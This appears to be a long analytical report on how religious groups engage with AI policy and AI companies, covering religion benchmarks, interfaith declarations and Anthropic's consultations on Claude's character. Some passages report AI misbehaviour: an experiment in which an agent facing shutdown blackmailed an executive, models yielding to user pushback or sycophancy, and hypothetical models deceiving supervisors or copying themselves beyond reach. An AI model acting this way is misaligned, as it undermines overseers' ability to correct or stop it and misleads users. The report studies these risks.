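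Gong's approach and the red line are compatible, since a machine with good values would presumably be safer. But when nobody knows how to instil those values reliably, the red line would require companies to wait, whereas Gong calls for guardrails and better values but sets no point at which development must stop.

### Moral Compass and the universities' test

In Athens the participants launched an initiative called Moral Compass. It is meant to bring religious and technical people together, teach religious leaders about AI's effects on society and spiritual life, and develop tests of whether AI systems are consistent with ethical and religious values. Deaton had promised a basic course after the Rome summit, so that clergy would not feel "outgunned" by technical experts.

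The testing is the furthest along of the three. Gong had announced it in Rome. Researchers from Brigham Young University, Baylor, Notre Dame and Yeshiva University now carry it out as the Consortium for Evaluating Faith and Ethics in AI. Deaton wanted it to produce a kind of seal of approval, with grades from A to F.

*Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (Wingate, Carty and colleagues, 2026) presents the consortium's main study, which tested whether AI models bring up religion when a question about grief, forgiveness or marriage doesn't mention it. The study used 343 questions, mostly from real conversations with ChatGPT, with some from the consortium's partners. In a survey, 1,125 Americans each rated ten questions from one to five on whether they would expect an answer to refer to religious ideas, practices or leaders. The average rating was about three, which meant "maybe".

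The researchers kept the 150 questions on which the models differed most from people's expectations and asked 27 models each one once. Another AI model scored the answers, giving full marks for any mention of a religion, a religious leader or a religious practice, even meditation. The average score was 0.084 out of 1, so the models mentioned religion in roughly one answer in twelve. Grok 4.20 did so noticeably more often than the others.

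The researchers chose the questions with the largest gaps, which partly explains the gap they report. The test can be used to compare models fairly, but it doesn't measure how often they leave out religion in ordinary conversations. A "maybe" from the public is also weak evidence that an answer without religion lacks something.

Some details are also doubtful. Wingate and colleagues print a GPT-5.4 answer about past mistakes as an example with no religious content, but the answer suggests talking to a "spiritual advisor". They criticise another answer, about the age of the universe, for giving the scientific figure without mentioning creation stories, which is a strange complaint about a factual question. They write in their summary that models rarely mention religion when people ask about grief, but grief is one of the higher-scoring subjects in their results.

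They don't accuse the companies of hostility to religion. They suspect that nobody planned the omission, since the published guidelines for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models hardly mention religion.

*When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (Israelsen, Carty and colleagues, 2026), a second consortium study, has a better design. The researchers told 20 models that a lifelong member of one religion felt drawn to another, and then reversed the two. They used 14 groups, including atheists and agnostics, which gave 182 combinations. A model with no preference would be equally encouraging in both directions, so the researchers didn't need to decide what the right advice was. On average the models favoured Catholics, Bahá'ís and Sikhs, and were least favourable to atheists, agnostics and Jehovah's Witnesses. Models that seldom raise religion themselves therefore seem quite warm towards it once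 a user does, which complicates the view that they are secular.

The omission also looks fairly easy to correct. *JaleesBench* (Kadous and Olsen, 2026) tested how well eight AI systems advised Muslims facing moral dilemmas. For seven of the eight, stating that the user was a practising Muslim improved the advice more than adding a one-page guide afterwards did. But all eight gave worse advice, on average, once the user pushed back.

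### Does this work serve the red line?

It could do so indirectly. To argue about superintelligence with authority, religious groups need people who understand the technology and have contacts in the companies, and Moral Compass may provide both. A consortium that can question 27 models about marriage could also recruit engineers to test whether a model resists being shut down. The finding that models give worse advice under pressure is already a little closer to safety research, since a system that stops behaving well when someone insists is hard to rely on.

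The tests the consortium has described so far have little to do with control. In Rome the team listed seven categories, including accuracy about religion, suitability for children and performance in several languages. The category closest to the red line is "human centered", which is vague. A model could score well on accuracy about religion and still copy itself to servers where nobody could stop it. A good grade might even weaken the red line, because a company could advertise it while training the kind of system that the signatories said nobody should develop yet.

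The consortium could instead work on the clause's conditions. The signatories made superintelligence depend on what the public wants, and the researchers have shown they can survey more than a thousand people. They could ask members of churches and synagogues whether they want superintelligence at all, and what would change their minds. The training for clergy could include the same questions.

Deaton's plan to pressure the companies has a more basic limitation. He wants believers to use their "consumer power", which makes sense when a chatbot ignores religion or harms children, because parents can cancel a subscription. But if a company develops a much more powerful model only for its own researchers, believers have no subscription to cancel.

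## The G20 Interfaith Forum, Religions for Peace and the Astana Congress

The permanent interfaith organisations exist partly to lobby governments. The G20 Interfaith Forum, founded in 2014, meets every year ahead of the G20 summit but has no formal place at it. Richardson, in *How Multifaith and Interfaith Efforts Can Foster Ethical Dialogue and Collaboration*, describes it as "an informal engagement group". Its co-chair, Katherine Marshall, says it seeks "seats at a table", according to the Berkley Center's *Raising Religious and Interfaith Voices on the Global Agenda* (2026).

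The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why the G20 Should Listen to Faith Leaders in Utah* reports that the G20 Interfaith Forum met in Salt Lake City in October 2026, with people from more than fifty countries and thirty-five religious traditions. The programme covered AI alongside hunger, human trafficking and the Olympics. The forum intended its recommendations for the G20 leaders' summit in Miami in December.

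### A paper for an American presidency

The country that chairs the G20 sets its priorities, and for 2026 the United States made AI innovation one of them. It wants faster development and adoption, economic growth, and stronger manufacturing and supply chains. The forum planned reports "aligned with the priorities set by the G20 host country" while recasting them in religious terms (G20 Interfaith Forum's *Faith, Policy, and the Future*).

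The G20 Interfaith Forum's first formal policy paper on AI is *AI Innovation and Human Dignity* (Richardson, 2026). Richardson says the paper should encourage "constructive policy dialogue with the Trump Administration". In keeping with that aim, she writes that the focus of an executive order directing AI development towards "human flourishing, economic competitiveness, and national security" aligns with that of religious leaders. Her only objection is that its scope should be global. This reading is generous, since the order promotes AI and many of the leaders she surveys want to restrain it.

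The drafters don't defer to Washington on everything. They want a ban on autonomous weapons, while the United States has refused even to negotiate a treaty on them. They also want governments to write freedom of religion into global AI rules. In 2025, only 12 of the 38 countries in an alliance for religious freedom signed a statement on AI. The United States did not sign, although its State Department supports the alliance. A wish to please Washington therefore can't fully explain what the drafters left out.

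### What the drafters recommend

Richardson, the forum's communications director, wrote with John Havens, who has led AI ethics work at the engineering association IEEE, and Will Jones of the Future of Life Institute, the organisation behind the Statement on Superintelligence.

They ask religious communities to teach AI literacy and to build benchmarks that test whether a model answers questions about a religion as its followers would. They ask governments to protect religious freedom, deny AI systems legal personhood, create a global task force on AI and children, and agree on an international standard with regulatory oversight.

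The international standard lists a ban on autonomous weapons sixth among seven things that AI companies should have to do, between cooperation with religious groups and cheap AI for poorer countries. The ban gets the highest grade on the scale, but its wording is careless. Only governments can ban a weapon, though a company can refuse to build one, and many arms manufacturers would not count as AI companies. The drafters also don't define the weapons or make an exception for missile defence.

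Their demand about children is more fully developed. Companies would have to verify that any AI system is safe and beneficial for young people before deploying it widely. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, as the red line on superintelligence does, and an inspector could check whether a company had done the tests. But the demand covers only effects on young people and applies only before wide deployment, so a company could train a superintelligence and use it internally without verifying anything.

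None of the recommendations mentions superintelligence, extinction or human control. The closest one calls for companies to cooperate with governments and religious groups on "safe and ethical development", which could include preventing a loss of control but doesn't have to.

### Advanced AI in other people's words

The drafters knew about the larger dangers, because they report other people's views of them. They cite the Vatican's International Theological Commission, which describes an "intense race" to get from self-improving AI systems to AGI, and mention the evangelical letter to President Trump against uncontrollable machines. They also write that Buddhists influenced by Western thought often emphasise existential risk, while some Eastern Buddhists welcome robot monks.

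Their longest passage on the subject describes the Future of Life Institute, its warnings about the race to AGI and its call to prohibit superintelligence. They say the call drew support from Jewish, Hindu, Sikh and African religious leaders as well as Christians. The institute's press release suggested narrower support, since the three religious signatories it highlighted were all Christians.

All this would earn high grades if the forum had adopted it. But the drafters' summary of religious leaders' concerns lists warfare, the environment and unequal access to AI, then the effects on young people, then privacy and religious belief. The treatment of safety narrows in the same way. The executive summary recommends benchmarks for "safety and fairness", but the section on benchmarks covers only how accurately models present religious teaching.

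The list of sources behind the paper also includes Patriarch Kirill of Moscow's 2024 warning about apocalyptic risks from AI and an English bishop's remarks on superintelligence in the House of Lords. Neither appears in the paper, although the drafters may have had other reasons not to quote Kirill, who supports Russia's war in Ukraine. The list describes a proposal by James Petrie, an engineer, to enforce a limit on advanced AI by building thousands of small "security blocks" into each AI chip. These would check for a valid licence and stop the chip from working without one.

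In the same appendix, the G20 Interfaith Forum objects that AI companies treat AGI as a scientific reality when "no common empirical definition" of it exists, and that the idea serves the companies' economic agendas. Havens wrote part of the appendix. He and Jones may have disagreed, and co-writers often leave out subjects they disagree on.

The objection is reasonable, but it doesn't apply to the Pro-Human AI Declaration's demands for an off-switch and a ban on systems that resist shutdown, because neither depends on a definition of AGI.

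### Georgetown in May, a webinar in June

The forum discussed the draft at Georgetown University in Washington on 26 May, the day of the Athens summit. Wadsworth's *Artificial Intelligence and Human Dignity* (2026) summarises the discussion without naming the speakers. Participants wanted rigorous testing before gradual deployment, with humans in control by default and always in control of lethal decisions. One said that "technology cannot move faster than our ability to control it". Participants also preferred enforceable constraints to voluntary ones and wanted the United States and China to cooperate.

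This last remark could refer equally to loss of control or to slow legislation. Wadsworth's summary mentions neither superintelligence nor extinction, so there is no sign that catastrophic risk came up at Georgetown and was then left out of the paper. The paper covers it at greater length than the discussion did.

The general demand for human control did get lost. The paper is dated 9 May but discusses Pope Leo's encyclical and Elder Gong's speech in Athens, both of which came out later that month, so somebody must have revised it. The recommendations still contain neither that demand nor any mention of China. In an overview that shares the paper's title, *AI Innovation and Human Dignity*, Wadsworth (2026) later listed the same recommendations and invited comments on them before the Salt Lake City meeting.

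The participants also came closer to discussing AGI than they may have realised. Their strongest concern was work. They feared a "possibly permanent" displacement of workers and were openly sceptical of retraining, the usual remedy. In earlier technological transitions, many workers eventually found other jobs because machines could do only some kinds of work. For displacement to be permanent across the economy, AI would have to do most of the new jobs as well, which is close to the definition of AGI.

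Three weeks later, at a forum webinar on 18 June, people connected with the paper spoke much more bluntly. Wadsworth (2026) reports in *AI and Faith* that when somebody asked about credible worst cases, Chris Scammell of the Buddhism & AI Initiative, who had contributed to the paper, named human extinction and a permanent "authoritarian lock-in" of power. He also described an experiment in which an AI agent that learned of its coming shutdown usually blackmailed the executive responsible. He gave a Buddhist explanation, that a language model plays one character after another, like someone dreaming, and mistakes the role for a self that it must defend.

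Jones told the same audience about the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which a wider coalition wrote and the forum has joined. By joining, the forum endorsed a ban on superintelligence, but it left the ban out of the recommendations it drafted for the governments that could impose one.

It planned to release finished reports in October, so it had time to add the ban. At that meeting the Vatican's ambassador to the United States, Archbishop Gabriele Caccia, said that innovation alone doesn't tell people what is good (Kathpress' *USA*), a view that an American official in charge of promoting innovation could have agreed with.

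### Religions for Peace drops its own subject

Religions for Peace began in 1970, when religious leaders met amid fears of nuclear war, and it now works through interreligious councils in many countries. In June 2026 it published several texts on AI within four weeks, and comparing them shows what its leaders kept and removed.

On 1 June 2026 Religions for Peace published *Marrying Wisdom to Action*, an article based on the views of Rabbi David Rosen, one of its co-presidents. Rosen argues that profit drives technology faster than anyone can develop ethics for it, which leaves moralists playing a permanent "game of catch-up". He wants religious leaders to get involved early, before people become "too intoxicated by the tools" to listen. The article's four objectives are almost entirely about weapons, disarmament and security. They include developing a shared multifaith position on AI weapons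 and influencing the policies that govern them.

The article comes closest to discussing advanced AI when it mentions that Anthropic had withheld a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, as too dangerous for wide release. It doesn't explain the danger or recommend a response. It also quotes a chatbot's answer on whether AI needs ethics as evidence that "even AI itself" is concerned. This is odd evidence to use, because speakers at the organisation's council meeting later that month insisted that algorithms have no conscience.

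A day later, Religions for Peace (2026) warned that AI was spreading without ethical consideration and "with potentially catastrophic results". It did not say what the catastrophe would be, and the statement's next paragraphs are about education, public discourse, electricity and water. On the scale, the statement at most alludes to the larger dangers.

The discussion paper for the council, Religions for Peace's *Forging Paths for Shared Sacred Flourishing* (2026), asks more specifically about meaningful human control over weapons. When the council met in Mauritius from 23 to 25 June, its AI panel included Muslim leaders from Egypt and Azerbaijan and a representative from Peru. The speakers worried particularly about conflict. They wanted an ethical framework that would be both "a brake" and "a compass", and one asked why people would "replace conscience with a mathematical calculation" (Religions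 for Peace's *Action Over Rhetoric* (2026)).

The council then adopted Religions for Peace's *The Port Louis Resolution* (2026), which doesn't mention AI weapons. The resolution repeats the sentence about AI spreading without ethical limits almost unchanged, but replaces the "potentially catastrophic results" with a threat to public discourse and a "severe, hidden environmental toll". The council pledges to raise public awareness of the ethics of technology and asks regulators to implement "stringent ethical AI guidelines", drawing on the pope's encyclical. The resolution doesn't mention any of the four larger risks.

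The council's demand that states "immediately abandon violence" as a way of settling conflicts could be said to cover autonomous weapons, because a state that complied would have no use for them. But no government is likely to comply, whereas dozens already support binding rules on these weapons and might have welcomed the council's help. The same resolution is more specific on other subjects. It calls for holding countries to caps on greenhouse gas emissions and for giving legal protection to money set aside for health and education.

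### The Muslim Council of Elders in Geneva, and Astana

Mohamed Abdelsalam, who sat on the Mauritius panel, is secretary-general of the Muslim Council of Elders, a body of Muslim scholars based in Abu Dhabi. On 8 July the council and Globethics, an ethics organisation, held a session at AI for Good, a summit run by the UN's telecommunications agency. The Muslim Council of Elders (2026) calls it the first session in the summit's history to bring religious leaders and the technology industry together. The four panellists it names, none of whom represented the council, were an expert on media standards, an executive from a Tunisian telecoms company, an ethicist representing the Vatican, and Chinmay Pandya, a Hindu leader.

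Pandya said that people should not delegate decisions about dignity, freedom and moral responsibility "entirely to machines". This wording would still let them delegate most of such a decision. Pandya belongs to the Hindu movement that had co-hosted the Haridwar meeting with Stuart Russell ten months earlier, so he had probably heard the argument about superintelligence. The council's account of the session doesn't mention that argument.

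Alessandra Sala, the standards expert, argued that companies adopt ethical practices more readily when these create value for the business. This is probably true of labelling images or protecting customers' data, but the argument offers little help with the most advanced systems, where being careful may mean delaying a product while a competitor releases one. Brian Patrick Green, the Vatican's representative, warned of "ethics washing", in which companies use talks with religious leaders to look responsible without changing anything. The participants agreed that dialogue should lead to practical policies but didn't name one.

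Unlike these bodies, the Congress of Leaders of World and Traditional Religions is hosted by a government, that of Kazakhstan, in Astana. Its September 2025 declaration includes a clause on AI. The UN has circulated the declaration to every member state as document A/80/425, but circulation requires no vote and creates no obligations. The table below does not include the Astana clause.

| Text or meeting, 2026 | AGI or superintelligence | Loss of control | Autonomous weapons | Extinction |
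|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum paper, views of others | Named with a specific demand | Named with a specific demand | Named with a specific demand | Alluded to |
| Forum paper, recommendations | Absent | Alluded to | Named with a specific demand | Absent |
| Georgetown meeting | Alluded to | Alluded to | Named with a specific demand | Absent |
| Forum webinar | Named with a specific demand | Named with a specific demand | Absent | Named |
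| Religions for Peace article on Rosen | Alluded to | Absent | Named | Absent |
| Religions for Peace discussion paper | Absent | Absent | Named | Absent |
| Port Louis Resolution | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Muslim Council of Elders session | Absent | Alluded to | Absent | Absent |

### Harms their members already know

These organisations have good reason for their emphasis. Religious communities run schools, hospitals and relief networks, so they meet people whom AI has already harmed. Richardson describes a lawsuit over a teenager who became dependent on a chatbot and killed himself. A priest or imam who has counselled such a family can tell a legislator things an engineer can't, but has no special knowledge of whether a model will resist being shut down.

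Many of their members also live in countries that have hardly begun to benefit from AI. At the Mauritius meeting, Charles McNeill, an adviser on rainforests, said that 3.4 billion people live in countries that spend more on interest to foreign creditors than on health or education. A religious council in one of these countries may well find the cost of access to AI more urgent than the next AI system built by a laboratory in California.

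Religious groups also have limited influence. Participants in the closing session at Georgetown said that these groups carry most weight when they "lead with an offer rather than an ask", and considered sovereign debt the most promising campaign for the forum. An organisation that follows this advice would offer help, such as teaching parents about chatbots, before asking a superpower to stop a technology race.

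This explains why present harms come first, but it is a weaker reason for leaving out the other risks. Religions for Peace was founded out of fear of a nuclear war that has never happened, and its International Council has decided to set up climate initiatives, although much of the damage from climate change is still to come. The forum had already joined a declaration against superintelligence, so adding an eighth item on the subject to its list for AI companies would not have been a new commitment. The argument also doesn't explain why the Port Louis Resolution omits weapons, because armies are already using increasingly autonomous ones.

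### Who has asked for anything enforceable?

Unlike Religions for Peace and the Muslim Council of Elders, the G20 Interfaith Forum has drafted demands that a government could turn directly into law. Under such laws, courts could hold providers liable for what their systems do, and a regulator could block a product whose maker had not tested it on behalf of children. The G20 can't impose these demands because its declarations don't bind its members, so each country would have to pass its own laws. The United Kingdom takes over the G20 presidency in 2027, which some of the forum's participants see as a major opportunity.

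Religions for Peace asks regulators for guidelines, which are not laws, even when stringent. Rosen had gone further and suggested working with particular governments that could turn ethical guidelines into "hard legislation". He admitted that his organisation has "not been particularly good at marrying our wisdom to political action". Participants in the Muslim Council of Elders' session asked for partnerships.

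The Port Louis Resolution is stricter with the organisation's own members than with AI companies. It instructs every regional network to draw up an action plan immediately and to report progress before the next world assembly, in the United Arab Emirates in 2027. A network concerned about autonomous weapons could address them in its plan.

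## The Faith-AI Covenant and the companies' talks with religious leaders

OpenAI and Anthropic sent representatives to meet religious leaders at the first Faith-AI Covenant roundtable, held in New York on 30 April 2026. Joanna Shields, a former technology executive who helps lead the project, wants it to produce a "set of norms or principles" that companies will abide by, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Tech is turning increasingly to religion* (2026). The heads of both companies had signed the 2023 warning about extinction, so one would expect religious leaders to discuss the most advanced AI in this dialogue more than in any other.

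### The organisers and their plan

The Interfaith Alliance for Safer Communities, which convenes the Covenant, is a Geneva organisation founded in 2018. The Decoder's *Anthropic and OpenAI sit down with religious leaders to seek ethical advice* lists its earlier subjects as extremism, radicalisation, human trafficking and child protection. Its partner is Precognition, a London AI firm whose chief executive, Shields, worked at Google and Facebook before entering British politics.

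IBTimes UK's *New York Hosts Inaugural Faith-AI Covenant Roundtable* lists many participants, including the New York Board of Rabbis, the Sikh Coalition, the Hindu Temple Society of North America, the Archdiocese of Newark, a mosque, a Won Buddhist group and the Latter-day Saints. The World Council of Churches, which has opposed autonomous weapons since 2013, and the Buddhism & AI Initiative also took part. Chris Scammell of the Buddhism & AI Initiative named human extinction as a worst case at a G20 Interfaith Forum webinar seven weeks later. IBTimes UK and The Philadelphia Inquirer report no similar remark from the New York meeting, which followed the Chatham House rule.

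The organisers planned more roundtables during 2026, but accounts differ on where. IBTimes UK lists Beijing, Bengaluru, Nairobi, Paris and Singapore, with a final summit in Abu Dhabi. It describes these six cities as spread across six continents, but they are on three. clawdbytes (2026), an anonymous blog that summarises the organisers' material, lists Shanghai instead of Beijing and adds Rome. Each roundtable was meant to have 40 to 60 senior participants.

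The organisers hope the participants will agree on shared principles at these meetings and formally adopt them in Abu Dhabi. A steering group chaired by Shields would then oversee a 12-month plan for monitoring whether the participants keep their pledges. This would be a modest improvement on the Rome Call, which has no one doing that job. But the pledges are voluntary, clawdbytes found no details of any enforcement, and Shields would be in charge of monitoring AI companies while running a firm in the same industry.

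The third roundtable took place in Nairobi on 13 October, leaving three or four more, depending on which list is used, before a summit due by the end of the year. Nine days later, Christian Daily International's *African faith leaders discuss AI safety and ethics at Nairobi roundtable* (2026) still described the Covenant as an attempt to establish principles, so the participants had presumably not agreed on any. Until they do, this report can apply the scale it uses for the other texts only to the agenda.

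### Three questions for an AI company

Talks between religious leaders and AI companies can be about three different questions. The first is how a chatbot should treat its users. If a widow writes to it every night, for example, it could keep her talking or suggest that she ring her sister. The second is whether the chatbot describes religions in ways their followers would recognise, such as when someone asks what Hindus believe about death. The third is whether the company should train a successor that outperforms everyone. A company could take excellent advice on the first two questions and never reconsider the third.

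The first question, how a model should behave, took up most of the agenda in New York. According to IBTimes UK, the participants asked what happens when people turn to AI for reassurance and moral judgment, and what developers then owe them. The organisers were particularly worried about young people who use chatbots as companions. In Nairobi the participants discussed protecting children and keeping extremists from spreading their messages with AI. *Why faith leaders must be at the table*, a Kenyan newspaper article by the alliance's head, Al Marzouqi, begins with young Africans who ask AI the questions they once took to parents, pastors and imams. These subjects follow naturally from the alliance's existing work on child protection and radicalisation.

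The second question, how models represent religions, also came up. The organisers want to preserve religious heritage online, and participants in Nairobi discussed how AI systems represent African languages and values.

Neither IBTimes UK nor clawdbytes mentions the third question among the organisers' aims. The organisers warn of "unprecedented risks", but their examples are vulnerable people, digital harms and the erosion of truth. None of these examples concerns superintelligence, loss of control, autonomous weapons or extinction. The organisers' approach to companies may help explain this. They offer AI executives "trust beyond compliance", early warning of cultural and ethical problems, and a part in writing global ethical benchmarks. Executives who accepted that offer would not expect to be told to stop building something.

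At least one religious participant, the Greek Orthodox Archdiocese of America, is working on such demands elsewhere. Its project, "AI Red Lines in Orthodox Theology", has a grant from the Future of Life Institute, according to the Huffington Ecumenical Institute (2026). The archdiocese can therefore discuss prohibitions there, but the companies attend only the talks about how chatbots should behave.

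### Anthropic's own meetings

Anthropic had started separate talks a month before the New York roundtable. In late March it hosted about 15 Christians from churches, universities and business at its headquarters for two days, which included a private dinner with senior researchers, according to a Washington Post report summarised by Beliefnet (2026). Greg Cootsona, who runs AI and Faith, the group behind the courses for churches and mosques, recalls Anthropic staff saying, "These questions have become too big for us" (Scientific American's *The pope is warning about AI*).

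Meghan Sullivan, a Notre Dame philosopher who attended one of the meetings, described the format to Fauria (2026) for *To make AI morally good, tech companies are turning to religion*. Staff first explained their models in lay terms, and then the guests responded. The questions ranged from whether humans have souls to whether third graders should use a chatbot when they learn to read. Sullivan found the discussions "pretty nerdy" and more rigorous than those she had had with other technology companies.

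The March meetings were meant to improve Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out the values and behaviour it wants from its model. Brian Patrick Green, a technology ethicist at Santa Clara University who attended, says the company has realised that it can't write a rule for every case, so it tries to give the model a general disposition to behave well. Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026) calls this "moral formation". By May the company had consulted people from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. It wanted to learn, among other things, how a character stays firm under pressure and doesn't slide into sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

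Scientific American adds that Anthropic expanded its talks in late April to include Jews, Hindus, Sikhs and others. These talks may well have been the Covenant roundtable, which included the same religions.

This work has some bearing on loss of control, because a model that keeps its values when it has a strong incentive to drop them is less likely to deceive the people supervising it. Elder Gong made a similar argument in Athens when he asked developers to give AI systems reasons as well as rules. But good character and human control are different safeguards, and people most need control when a system's character has turned out badly and they have to stop it.

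According to the Cosmos Institute, the participants discussed whether a model threatened with shutdown is a tool about to go silent or a creature facing death. In the Washington Post extract quoted by beSpacific's *Anthropic Asks Christian Leaders for Help Steering Claude’s Spiritual Development*, a participant says that some staff didn't want to rule out having moral duties to what they were creating, while others found the idea unhelpful. If such duties exist, switching a model off might need a justification. The off-switch provision in the Pro-Human AI Declaration assumes that it needs none. The participant quoted in the Post also saw senior staff become emotional about how AI development had gone and might go, so at least some worry about the future was present at the talks.

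Anthropic's most concrete result came from a session with scholars of neuroscience and character formation rather than clergy. The scholars repeatedly raised the idea that a mentor can serve as an external conscience. Researchers then gave Claude a tool it could call mid-task for a short reminder of its ethical commitments. Claude tended to use it just before consequential actions, often noting its own conflict of interest. When the researchers built the tool into Claude's decision loop, misaligned behaviour was markedly less frequent on several internal tests.

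Anthropic gave no figures in May and said it was still working out how much of the effect came from the reminder and how much from the pause. One way to find out would be to give the model a tool that returns an irrelevant message. Even if the reminder itself helps, a system that had set out to deceive its developers could read it and continue to deceive them.

Other companies have said less about how they use religious advice. Fauria reports that people from Meta, Google and Amazon have met with the Vatican. *US bishops form new task force over AI concerns* (Christian, 2026) reports that US Catholic bishops have also been meeting technology leaders.

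### Public relations, or a distraction?

Brian Boyd, who signed the April letter on AI weapons, is the Future of Life Institute's liaison to religious groups. He told the Associated Press, in a report that The Philadelphia Inquirer published, that "there's some aspect of PR" to the companies' talks with religious leaders. But he also thought that the companies were belatedly recognising a moral obligation and that some of their staff were asking earnest questions.

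Some of the Christians who went to Anthropic in March wondered whether the company wanted political allies, because it was in dispute with the Pentagon and Trump supporters in the industry accused it of lobbying for too much regulation. Green reports this in the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *Can AI be a ‘Child of God’?*, and says he found the staff sincere. "It's not ethics washing", he told Scientific American, arguing that religious thinkers would soon notice a pretence and the company would find it hard to recover from the backlash. However, Green himself warned about ethics washing at the Geneva session in July.

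Carissa Véliz, an AI ethicist at Oxford, doubts that it makes sense to ask whether executives mean what they say, and would look instead at what they do and at the incentives in their business model. This is a better test, because sincere people can work for a company that earns more by moving faster. Véliz also worries that religious language encourages tribal loyalty and gives leaders more power to inspire obedience. Consistent with that worry, the Cosmos Institute says that Anthropic gave some guests bound copies of Claude's constitution, and that several of them thought it had been designed to look like scripture.

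Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the nonprofit Humane Intelligence and was US science envoy for AI under President Biden, calls the meetings a distraction at best, and at worst a way of "diverting attention from things that really matter". She thinks Silicon Valley naively expected to find universal ethical principles, failed, and has now turned to religion to deal with the grey areas.

Shields argues for the Covenant on the grounds that "Regulation can't keep up with this", whereas religious leaders have long experience of looking after people's moral safety and have billions of followers. But the Covenant hasn't moved quickly either, with three roundtables in its first five and a half months. A slow regulator can also eventually fine a company, while a steering group with voluntary pledges can't. Her argument better supports having both the Covenant and regulation. A religious leader can advise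 Anthropic and also lobby Congress, and some of the groups at the New York roundtable do campaign for laws.

Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, objects that the companies in these talks treat building the technology as a given and ask only how to make the result good, when people "need to question whether we want to be building these things at all". Anthropic's co-founder Chris Olah came close to confirming this in a speech at the launch of the pope's encyclical in May. In the speech, which Anthropic published, he said the company's talks with leaders of many traditions had found one shared conviction, that "if this technology is coming, it must go well". His "if" leaves open whether the technology should be built, but Anthropic assumes in its talks on moral formation that it will be.

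### Religion as a rule book

The anthropologist Webb Keane, of the University of Michigan, raised a different objection in October. He told Fauria that people usually think of religion as a rule book, a picture that comes from religions with scriptures, which in practice means the Abrahamic ones. A company that believes it can extract moral principles from any religion will get the most from those that look like rule books, so it risks giving them priority and distorting traditions whose followers don't see them mainly as systems of ethics.

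Tomoko Masuzawa, a historian of the idea of world religions, says that the people who practised Buddhism and Hinduism did not regard them as clearly bounded traditions before European scholars arrived. If she is right, organisers who invite a delegate from each religion are using a European way of dividing up religions, however diverse the delegates seem.

OpenAI is the company most exposed to this criticism. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2025 that ChatGPT should reflect a "weighted average, or whatever, of humanity's moral view". That would require choosing the weights. Weighting by number of believers would favour Christians and Muslims, while weighting by number of texts would favour whoever has published most. The average might also match no one's view. If one religion forbids eating meat and another permits it, neither would accept a midpoint as its own position. Paolo Carozza,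 a legal scholar on Meta's Oversight Board, fears that AI mixes traditions in this way and "therefore makes sense of none of it".

Anthropic replies that it doesn't want to align Claude with any one tradition and is looking for "careful, accumulated thinking on how good character actually forms". This partly answers Keane, because forming a character involves mentors, habits and practice, which are much closer to religion as people live it than a list of rules is. It answers Carozza less well, because Carozza's worry is specifically about accumulation.

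The Covenant's organisers have a harder task than Anthropic because they want a single set of principles. Rabbi Diana Gerson of the New York Board of Rabbis, who attended the first roundtable, said that religious communities "see priorities differently". A list that all these communities accepted might be as general as the Rome Call.

The university consortium's study of conversion suggests that models already treat religions unequally. The pattern is not the one Keane would predict, because the models responded coolly to Jehovah's Witnesses, who rely heavily on scripture.

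Keane's warning applies least to a prohibition. A Sikh, a Catholic and an atheist can agree that nobody should build a machine that people can't switch off, and they don't have to turn their ways of life into instructions for a chatbot to agree on this.

### What access has bought

The religious participants have learned something about how the models work, talked directly with people who build them, and had a chance to comment on Claude's constitution. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that religious and ethics leaders helped make that document, but doesn't identify a passage that changed because of them. In May, Anthropic said only that it hoped the conversations "might inform" the constitution, the values it trains into Claude and the behaviour it tests. Green remembers that everyone in the session he attended wanted to listen, but that it was unclear how anyone should use what they heard.

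Anthropic also uses the meetings to tell religious leaders what it expects from frontier AI and what it thinks should be done about the risks. This may be the most useful part for clergy who have never had such a briefing, provided they remember that the company has a large stake in these questions.

Neither Anthropic's post nor the participants who spoke to Scientific American and Fauria describe a religious leader asking a company to delay, limit or abandon a system, or a company agreeing to such a request. Anthropic says that many of its next conversations will be about work, institutions and the distribution of power. Religious leaders could reasonably make the request in the conversations about power, since a company that decides by itself whether to build superintelligence already has a great deal of it.

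## The Rome Declaration on AI and nuclear weapons

In July 2026, staff from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic attended another meeting with religious leaders, and this one ended with a call for slower AI development. More than 200 people, including Nobel laureates, nuclear weapons experts and cardinals, met on papal property at Castel Gandolfo. They adopted the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), which most reports call the Rome Declaration. One of its main words, "disarm", comes from an encyclical that Pope Leo XIV had released seven weeks earlier.

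### Magnifica Humanitas

Leo XIV is strictest about weapons. In *Magnifica Humanitas*, he writes that it is "not permissible to entrust lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions to artificial systems". He asks who answers for each decision, whether people have time for a moral judgment, and whether the technology protects civilians. He also wants investigators to be able to reconstruct how a system reached a decision, and countries to agree on a framework that curbs the technological arms race. He writes that lethal force must stay under "effective, self-aware and responsible human control". This control is a gate in Baum and Laux's sense, because a person has to decide before the weapon fires. These passages get the highest grade on the scale for autonomous weapons.

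Leo denies that a machine could be a more consistent moral agent than a human being, because moral judgment requires conscience and the recognition of another person. This doesn't answer the military argument for autonomous weapons, which depends only on whether the machines kill fewer civilians. He still wants developers to give AI systems good values and to let models "establish appropriate boundaries". That wording seems to allow a model to refuse some military work, which is what the Pentagon feared Claude would do.

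His view of AI that outperforms people is less clear. He says that AI systems often surpass human intelligence in speed and computing capacity but don't understand what they produce. He also writes that humanity "must never be replaced or surpassed", in a discussion of transhumanism, the hope of using technology to overcome the limits of the human condition. The line may therefore not be a rejection of superintelligence, though it sounds like one. He replies to transhumanists that people become "more than human" through God's grace. On the scale, the passage counts as alluding to superintelligence.

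Leo's remarks on how AI works have more to do with loss of control. He writes that current systems are "more 'cultivated' than 'built'", because developers create a framework in which the system grows rather than designing every detail, and that even developers understand little of what happens inside. He recommends, at times, "a slower pace in adopting AI", but this need not slow development, since a hospital can wait years before adopting a model while its maker trains the next one. He comes closer to addressing the pace of development when he says that AI must be disarmed, by which he means freed from a competition for "ever more powerful algorithms and larger datasets".

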